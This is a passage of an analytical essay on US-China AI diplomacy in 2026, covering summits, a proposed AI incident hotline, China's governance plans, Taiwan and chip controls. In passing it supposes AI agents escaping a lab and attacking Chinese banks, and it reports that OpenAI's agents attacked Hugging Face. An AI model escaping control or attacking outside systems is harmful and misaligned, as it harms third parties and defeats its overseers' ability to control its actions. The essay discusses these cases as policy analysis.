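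Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails but gave no details. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry said Trump wanted cooperation on "super intelligence", but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control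 or stifle AI.

The leaders talked about AI in Shenzhen, but the follow-up session of the dialogue apparently did not take place, since neither government had announced one by early December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that trade officials, by contrast, held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on November 13. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, thought that farm trade was easier to make progress on than AI and chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust.

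The missed date is a bad sign but not a conclusive one. The Geneva meeting came six months after Biden and Xi's 2023 agreement, and only ten weeks had passed since the Washington summit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the channel still has no staff or definition of an incident by the spring, it will be reasonable to conclude that one or both governments cared more about announcing the channel than about setting it up.

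### China's proposals

China presents itself as the country that wants to cooperate. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the race, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. China called for common safety standards, help for poorer countries and a new world organization for AI cooperation, which it offered to host in the city. Xi Jinping again called for shared rules and technical standards at the same conference in July 2026.

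The plan gives other countries good reason to take part, especially those that worry about depending on American companies. It also suits China, because an organization in Shanghai would give Beijing more influence over international rules, and help for poorer countries would probably spread Chinese models and equipment. The plan does not commit China to stopping or delaying any model. An American official could reject the proposal on its merits, so American resistance to global governance is not only a product of race thinking.

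China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does in some respects. Companies must register chatbots and submit them for security assessments before offering them to the public. The government has been working on a broader AI law since 2023, and in December 2024 leading Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments. But the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and regulators use it to cover political content as well as dangerous capabilities. A company can work hard to control a model's political content while doing little to stop the model from helping with a cyberattack. The weak safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 suggest that this concern is justified.

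The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's equivalent of the foreign safety institutes, has a similar weakness. It brings together respected universities and laboratories, and it now gives foreigners a Chinese contact for discussing AI safety. But it works mainly as a network and a representative abroad, and it lacks the large government testing staff of its British counterpart. Its scientists may agree entirely with Western colleagues about a danger and still be unable to make a Chinese company address it.

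None of this shows that China's interest in safety is insincere. A government worried about social stability has its own reasons to want controllable AI. The incident channel would be an easy way to test how sincere that interest is, because China would either send useful warnings or not. The result would be easier to judge if the two countries agreed on what counts as an accident, as Gong Ke has suggested.

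### Taiwan, distrust and verification

China tends to suspend unrelated talks when it is angry about Taiwan. It suspended climate talks and several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. A falling-out over the island could easily stop the AI dialogue too, even if every American executive has stopped talking about a race.

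The two governments also have many specific grievances. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before the May summit, Washington had sanctioned Chinese firms for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Kratsios had accused Chinese groups of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China. Only the AI theft accusation has much to do with the AI race, and the other grievances would make an American official wary of Beijing in any case.

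Distrust limits what a hotline can do. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. A hotline for AI incidents will work only if the other side answers and believes what the caller says.

The channel should work best when a country has a selfish reason to use it. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American lab and starts attacking Chinese banks. Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident, to avoid retaliation. But if the lab caught the swarm before it reached the internet, China would mainly learn from a warning how capable American models were and how poorly the lab controlled them. Washington would have much less reason to share that near miss, even though it might offer the more useful safety lesson.

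Limits on AI development would be harder still, because each side would need to check that the other was obeying them. Inspectors would have to see records of how companies used their chips, and perhaps test the models themselves, because satellite pictures would not be enough. American labs that accuse Chinese competitors of copying them would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors. Engineers might find ways to prove some facts about a model without revealing how it works, but governments would have to trust those methods. A less competitive mood might make it easier to fund that research and admit inspectors, but it would not solve the technical problem.

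### Cooperation under chip controls

Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation means while America denies China the chips to build frontier AI. Her question became more pressing in November, when the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

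Whether the race story has crowded out cooperation depends on the kind of cooperation. The United States and China both gain from warning each other about accidents, keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions and stopping terrorists from using models to make a virus, whichever country is ahead. They don't need equal numbers of chips to do these things. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear missiles with it. In 1962 an American official publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy them.

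If the United States is years ahead and keeps China short of chips, a joint slowdown that froze AI at its current level would also freeze China's disadvantage, and Salib expects Beijing to refuse that kind of deal. American officials could relax some chip controls in exchange for verified limits on both countries, but Anthropic and much of Washington are reluctant to give the controls up.

Chip controls therefore obstruct the most ambitious kind of cooperation more than race talk does, but they barely affect the most modest kind. The Chinese delegation complained about the controls in Geneva before Aschenbrenner published his essay.

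### When fear of a race leads to talks

Rivals sometimes cooperate because they are afraid of each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to a direct line the following June, though they kept building missiles. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new AI channel to that line. The comparison is fair in this respect too, since neither government had to stop competing to agree to the channel.

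Bessent's explanation of the dialogue fits this pattern. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Allies have less need for a special channel to explain that an AI attack was an accident. Because China and the United States suspect each other, each has more to lose if the other misreads an incident.

But it is hard to tell which fear led them to negotiate. By September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and officials in both countries were worried about losing control of AI. That gave them a reason to talk even if neither cared who was ahead. They also wanted to extend a trade truce, and an agreement on AI made the summit look more productive. No available account of the negotiations shows that American race talk persuaded China to join them.

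What governments fear also affects what they will agree to. Governments that fear an accident have reason to slow down together, while those that mainly fear losing the race will look for agreements that let them go as fast as before, such as hotlines, exchanges of testing methods and statements about human control. The measures Trump and Xi accepted in September largely fit this second description. The race story did not keep them from talking, but it probably helped keep limits on AI development off the agenda.
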